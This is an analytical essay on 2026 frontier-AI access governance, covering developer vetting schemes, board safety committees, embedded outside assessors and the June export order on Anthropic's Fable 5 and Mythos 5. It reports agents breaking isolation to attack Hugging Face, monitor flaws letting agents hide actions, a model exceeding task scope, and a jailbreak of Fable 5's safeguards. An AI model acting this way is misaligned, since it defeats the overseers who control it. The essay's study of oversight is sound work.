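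People on both sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* describes an alliance of Nvidia and about 70 partners that shares open models with cyber defenders. The alliance cited an incident that defenders investigated using Chinese open models. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. Thinking Machines calls the net effect uncertain. That seems right, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever acts on them first, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

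### How far open models trail closed ones

Every tiered design has to deal with weights that others publish. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, a figure that *Beyond the Binary* repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year. The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that the gap may have narrowed further, although this rests on a journalist's description of the model as close to the frontier, not on a measurement in months.

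The programmer who writes as antirez finds the delay reassuring because similar models have already been available through an API for a while when an open model appears, so the world has had some warning. He worries more about leaks, since one employee with access and bad intentions could release a closed model that nobody outside has prepared for. This is a good reason to secure the weights, but it does not make a planned release safe. The warning helps only if defenders use it, and people can run public weights without the monitoring that API customers work under.

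The gap also limits what a committee's refusal can achieve. Suppose a committee takes three months to decide on a new model, and an open model of similar ability appears nine months after the new model. A refusal would then be effective for about six months. That may be enough time for software companies to fix flaws the model can find, but it is less clearly enough to prepare for a new biological threat. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and that some countries will allow publication whatever the others do. They claim only that tiers would make such releases rarer and more costly.

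The gap may differ between abilities. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous knowledge, especially in biology, comes from particular documents rather than general intelligence. A developer might therefore remove those documents before training and still publish a useful model. O'Brien and colleagues had some early success with this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. A more capable model might still work out what was removed, and developers could choose not to filter. But if enough of them did, open models could stay well behind in biology even after catching up in programming, and a committee would have more time to decide about biological abilities than about programming.

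## Access decided by the developers

The months before others match a new model are useful only if the right people can use it in the meantime. In 2026 the question of who should get access arose first with models that could find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose the users themselves.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Project Glasswing would give defenders the model first so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

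Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. In the announcement, Anthropic did not explain who had chosen the participants or how other organisations could apply.

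The criterion became clearer in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

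This is a sensible way to ration access. A hospital that runs a partner's software benefits from the partner's fixes without using the model itself. But the criterion favours large suppliers, and the hospital gets no help with software it wrote itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in the first group, and a company that knows its model thoroughly may still not know which water utility, for example, needs it most.

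Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. Wider access would not have made software proportionately safer, however. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

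Access continued to widen after an interruption in June, when a US export order forced Anthropic to suspend the successor model, Mythos 5. In August the company began offering the model's results to people without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. A business customer can instead have Mythos 5 scan its code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it to write an attack. This needs much less vetting if the customer owns the code, but a list of flaws in somebody else's software would help an attacker.

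### The Cyber Verification Program

In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the top tier of a larger scheme that other security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the scheme's three tiers. Approval loosens the safeguards that make a model refuse security work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
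|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For the two upper tiers, it must also attest that it has protections including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Attestation is quick, but it gives less assurance than an inspection. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier.

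Red Team Access depends heavily on credentials. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. An eight-month-old firm with neither an accreditation nor a public credit would not qualify, however skilled its staff, but it could still apply for Defense Access.

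According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company stores users' data to look for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. Exempt customers can use the programme without any retention, which presumably leaves less evidence if one of them misuses the model. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A refused applicant can still use the generally available models and can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

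### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI put more weight on identity checks in its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it opened in February 2026. A user submits a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, and then gets fewer refusals when asking for help with security work (Willison, 2026). In April, OpenAI planned to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

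OpenAI defended this approach by arguing that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it wanted to replace manual decisions with automated checks and objective evidence. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes the passage and adds that OpenAI must still make sure its checks keep out attackers.

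OpenAI's argument has some force, since thousands of applicants would overwhelm a committee like the Stanford board. But a photo ID reveals little about what an applicant plans to do. Willison noticed that for its most permissive models, OpenAI required a separate application form as well as ID.

By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration attack for a flaw that was already public. The same model wrote one for a verified defender. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also help with authorised tests on live systems. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable.

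Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Much of the vetting at both companies therefore determines which users get fewer refusals. This vetting achieves little if users can get around the public version's refusals, so a committee that vetted applicants would depend on safeguards that others had built.

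OpenAI also sets conditions for those it approves. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, while organisations could instead attest that their own login systems did so. According to the security site Botcrawl, OpenAI may restrict these models where it can see little about the user, such as on accounts that retain no data. The company's May announcement mentions monitoring for misuse, but no procedure for withdrawing access or contesting a refusal.

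Daybreak is OpenAI's wider programme for supplying models to defenders. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that its Blue tier provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, and its Red tier provides specialised models for riskier research. Security companies can also build OpenAI's models into their own products, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 major vendors. A company that wants to join submits a form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the company's work "a good fit", a vague criterion that gives a rejected vendor very little basis for contesting the decision.

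Smaller defenders may also struggle to pay. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for those short of resources. The subsidy widens access, and may also bring OpenAI customers who stay after it ends.

None of this vetting covers a developer's own use of its models. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and copied several of its private code repositories, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A committee that reviewed outside requests would not have considered this case, because no outsider had asked for access.

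### Safety committees on company boards

Some companies have internal safety committees. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat on the original committee but was no longer a member. OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

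This is a stronger power than the Stanford board would have had, because it does not depend on a manager accepting advice. But it covers whether and when OpenAI releases a model, so it does not help a hospital or testing firm that OpenAI has refused access. The committee's members are also directors of the organisation whose launches they review. In autumn 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after the system failed to stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The decision alone does not show how much the committee influenced it.

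Other companies have since promised something similar. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces part of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment. An "independent committee of the board" receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

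The accord is voluntary. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own.

On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). The companies were to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards were to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others. None of the four layers deals with who may use a model. A board committee could ask to see a company's refusals, but the accord does not require it to.

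### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI described its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as support for its commitments under the accord. Under these agreements, OpenAI grants the four organizations much deeper access than any customer gets.

An earlier pilot shows how tightly a company can control such access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting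 its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that the company could redact.

The pilot is good evidence that researchers can find serious problems in a short visit. It also suggests that a developer can show outsiders sensitive systems without handing over copies, although two researchers are far easier to supervise than a few hundred.

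The four new agreements differ in subject and access. Most of the details below come from the companies' statements, which thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Subject of the first assessment | What the assessor may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
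| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, records of its actions, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Selected unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

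Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce has about six weeks, and a second assessment of eight weeks is intended for early 2027. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

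The assessors also differ in their independence. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

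Critics mostly object that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because staff can point out what an assessor has missed. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list. Thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

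OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, a fired employee who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, was not persuaded. Huo reports him saying that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access and are not simply "hired to do a specific job".

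The reply is fair for a first attempt, and these assessments will probably uncover things that OpenAI's staff have missed. But the critics are right that the assessments are limited. OpenAI chose which training run to open, and an assessor who examines only that run can report what went wrong in it but cannot tell whether another run had a worse problem.

### Knowledge, speed and the developer's own interests

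Developers have a good case for keeping at least part of the access decision. They are usually the first to learn what a model can do. Many Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so they could start fixing software before the public knew the model existed. A committee that had to form, sign confidentiality agreements and read applications would have used up some of that time.

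Developers can also do routine vetting quickly. Under the earlier version of Anthropic's programme, a researcher writing in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) triggered Claude's safeguards one morning and received approval that afternoon. This is a single case, and Anthropic says high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. But few committees of outside experts could work even at that slower pace. The developer can also cut off a user as soon as it sees misuse.

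Letting developers choose who gets access is a problem because the choice affects their own income and their rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners of Glasswing, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, compete with security firms that did not get the model in April. This does not show that Anthropic chose them for commercial reasons. Any sensible list of companies that maintain critical software would include Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone. But Anthropic did not publish its reasons for passing over other candidates, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it chose partners on merit or for its own convenience.

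Commercial pressure can also lead a developer to grant access too freely. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) after the credits ran out, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8. Lower prices help small defenders, but they also mean the company needs more customers to earn the same revenue, and its own staff vet the applicants. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but an independent body would not have the same financial interest in growth.

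The same conflict affects the choice of evaluators. Companies fear that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason to vet them. It would also be an easy excuse for keeping out a critic.

A developer can probably detect a wrongful approval more easily than a wrongful refusal. If Anthropic approves an attacker, its monitoring may catch the misuse, and it can close the account. If it wrongly refuses a water company, it collects no data on the flaws that the company failed to find, and its staff have little reason to look for any. Outsiders could therefore add more by reviewing refusals and selection criteria than by approving every account. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. It did not say whether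 that body would choose who gets the model.

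## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government, rather than Anthropic, decided who could use two of the company's models. It acted under export law, although Anthropic's customers never receive the models' weights. This is the clearest case so far of a government directly controlling who may use a frontier model. A cabinet secretary made the decision by private letter, and no expert committee is known to have taken part.

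### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with two sets of safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5, which had the stricter safeguards, was on general sale, while only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg story that quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. The requirement covered a customer in Paris, a Canadian in New York on a work visa, and Anthropic's foreign staff in California. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil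 penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

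Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that there were now enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in Annex A of the letter or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

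Annex A named who could have a restricted model, which is roughly what an access committee does. But when *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the decision the next day, it was still unclear which companies were on the list. Anthropic said only that they operated and defended critical infrastructure, so a bank left off the list would not have known what to put right. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed bank could not count on keeping its access.

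On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of the two models. Commerce kept the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

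### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had acted after another company claimed to have found a way around Mythos's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The official said the administration had asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Semafor also reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

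These problems call for different remedies. If people can get around a model's safeguards, the developer needs to fix the safeguards for every user, American or foreign. If one partner is a security risk, the developer can remove that partner. An order based on nationality makes sense only as a response to the fear of foreign intelligence services, but this order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians.

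Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, reported the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as described by David Sacks, the Trump administration adviser. According to Sacks, the technique made a cyber weapon usable, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

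Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a method that broadly defeated its safeguards, but it argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could launch a model.

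After the dispute ended, Anthropic published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

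The company ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. If they are right, the order did little to keep this ability from China's intelligence services, because a Chinese company already offered it. But the tests do not show that the government was wrong to worry on 12 June. A technique that finds minor flaws on the first day might find serious ones after a week, and nobody could yet be sure how far this one would go. That seems a fair argument for a short pause while experts investigated.

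The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. This account and the official's could both be true if the alarm came only after the approval. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An independent panel might have settled at least the technical question, since outside experts could probably have repeated Anthropic's comparison within days using only Amazon's prompts and some models already on the market.

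Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the department shut the model down.

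### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Most US controls on exports of civilian technology are in the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually changes the controls by publishing a rule. It can act much faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the government does not publish the letter.

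Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The letters often come before a broader public restriction. The one to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

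Lutnick relied on two powers. One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing this, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict people from all other countries. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer can open an account through a friend in Berlin. That would be an argument for watching accounts closely, and perhaps for a wider order than usual, but it doesn't obviously justify cutting off all of Germany.

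The other power came from 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce may place interim controls on these technologies while it works out permanent ones, and the statute lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. This supports the government's case, because it shows that Congress expected Commerce to use letters of this kind. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

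The power applies to technologies that the government has first identified through a process involving several agencies and public notice. In a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. They also asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could resume.

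The order reached people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If an American firm shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its Seattle office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick applied the same reasoning to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It fits fairly well when a Canadian engineer at Anthropic works with the weights. The main legal dispute is whether it also fits when a Canadian types a question into Fable 5.

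### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the models. The government could most easily defend treating the weights as controlled technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. It might have barred some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

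Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on ordinary use. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor merely having potential access to technology is necessarily a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release of the model is a considerable stretch.

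BIS itself had taken a similar view of cloud computing. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside the export rules as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items and would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

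The government's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a process called distillation, and in effect get part of the technology. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes recover source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, but the regulations do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that risk does not count, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should. Besides, an order aimed at distillation could have limited how many questions each user asked.

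The government could also argue that the models' dangerous answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Users receive the answers, so this argument avoids the problem of release. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, but to justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

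Section 734.7 also exempts published software, meaning software that is already widely available, from the export rules. The Harvard essay describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic, which had put Fable 5 on general sale. But although a very large number of people could use Fable 5, Anthropic had not published its weights or code. Anthropic's strongest argument on release is that users never receive the model, which makes it harder to claim that the public already has it. A lawyer can argue both points in the alternative, but a court is unlikely to accept both. Mythos 5 has an even weaker claim to the exception because only selected partners could use it. A developer of open weights would have a much stronger claim, so the export rules may restrict a carefully guarded model more easily than one that anybody can download.

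Commerce had few better legal tools. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created a control category for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded from then on, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS did not formally remove the category until November 2026. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead list models with specified abilities in a temporary control category, which would let other developers know in advance what worried the government.

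Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which restored the company's access but left unsettled whether the government could issue such an order again.

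Under the law as it stood in June, the objectors seem to have the better case about ordinary users. Control over the weights has a much stronger legal basis. So a committee that decided who could receive the weights could probably build on existing export law, while one that decided who could open an API account would need clearer authority from Congress.

### The ordinary licence process

In his first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence. Export licensing has its own committees, which decide whether a particular recipient may have a particular item for a stated use. They are among the closest things the US government has to an access committee for technology. A 1995 executive order and part 750 of the export regulations set out the licensing stages and their deadlines.

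| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS decides the application or refers it to other departments | 9 days |
| Referral | The Departments of State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Officials from the departments discuss disagreements, and the chair, from Commerce, decides | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries decide by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
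| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries decide by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| The President | Settles any dispute that remains | 5 days to appeal |

The periods add up to 90 days, although the count can pause, such as while the applicant answers questions. Applications go to the committees only if the departments disagree. A department that doesn't respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection, so it can't block an export by ignoring the application.

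Suppose an American firm wants to sell a sensitive laser to a university in India. The Defense Department fears that the university will share it with a military laboratory, while the State Department considers the safeguards adequate. The Operating Committee hears both, and its chair approves the sale on the condition that BIS may inspect the laser. If Defense still objects, it has five days to take the case to the assistant secretaries. Several departments contribute expertise to the decision, and no single official below the President can delay it indefinitely.

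The applicant has no seat on these committees, and only the departments can take a case from one committee to the next. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must normally tell the firm why, as far as secrecy allows, and give it 20 days to respond. After a final refusal, the firm can appeal to the under secretary, but this review isn't independent because the under secretary heads BIS.

These stages apply once someone has asked for a licence, so none of them applied to the June letter, which imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic. Other agencies had some influence, since Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns. But there is no sign that State, Defense and Energy made formal recommendations, or that anyone who disagreed with Lutnick could take the matter to a committee. Anthropic did not get 20 days to respond before it lost access to its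 foreign customers, and the requirement had no end date. Lutnick also ended the dispute without using the licence process. He removed the requirement in later letters, first for the organisations in Annex A and then for everyone.

The ordinary process might not have served Anthropic better. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on 12 June and the departments had disagreed at every stage, it could have waited until September. An individual licence suits a single export to a single recipient, such as a laser sent to a university, and it might have suited Mythos 5, which had a limited group of partners. For a consumer product with a vast number of users, like Fable 5, requiring individual licences amounts to a ban. A Commerce spokesman defended the department's approach by pointing to its speed, and 18 days is fast for export control. But a small developer would probably have waited longer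 than Anthropic, which was worth more than $900 billion and could send senior staff to meet officials almost every day.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. A few days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models. The letter showed that the government could still compel a developer that declined to cooperate. Lutnick later spoke of having worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Fable 6 The Return of the King*.

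### Access by nationality

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and few online services do. An IP address shows only roughly where a user is, so it would misclassify both a French engineer in Boston and an American on holiday in Paris. A driving licence proves identity but not citizenship. Even a passport would not be enough, because the regulations treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so a German with a green card could use Fable 5 but her visiting brother could not.

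Business customers add another difficulty, because a company that builds a product on Fable 5 has its own users, and Anthropic may know nothing about them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on the nationality of people using AI. An American law firm with an office in Toronto, for example, might need separate software for some of its lawyers.

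With enough notice, Anthropic could have kept some Americans connected. It already checked the identity of organisations that wanted Mythos 5, and it might have asked them to confirm which of their staff were US citizens or permanent residents. But the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so a single mistake could have led to prosecution. Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening. The order therefore cut off American defenders from Mythos 5 too, which the government presumably did not want.

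Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order would have stopped a British security engineer from checking a hospital's software but let an American criminal keep his account. Foreign governments and companies had no say in the decision, and Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington for access. Some foreign governments and companies run software that American companies also use, so leaving its flaws unrepaired was not in America's interest either.

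With Annex A, Lutnick largely replaced nationality with organisation as the basis for access. An approved company could let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, and Anthropic only had to know which company it was dealing with. This is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule, and it makes the employer responsible for its own staff. The weakness is that an approved organisation may employ careless or disloyal people of any nationality.

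BIS used a similar test in November when it restricted remote access to advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or owned by a parent company there. The requirement does not depend on the nationality of each person who rents computing power. BIS published the rule and gave people 60 days to comment, but kept the power to impose the requirement on an individual firm by informing it.

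The rule covers chips rather than models, and its authority is also disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was not subject to the export regulations, and that the Remote Access Security Act was still only a proposal. But a data centre can at least find out where most of its corporate customers have their headquarters. This is harder when a customer rents through an intermediary, an arrangement the rule also covers. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers' identity and ownership.

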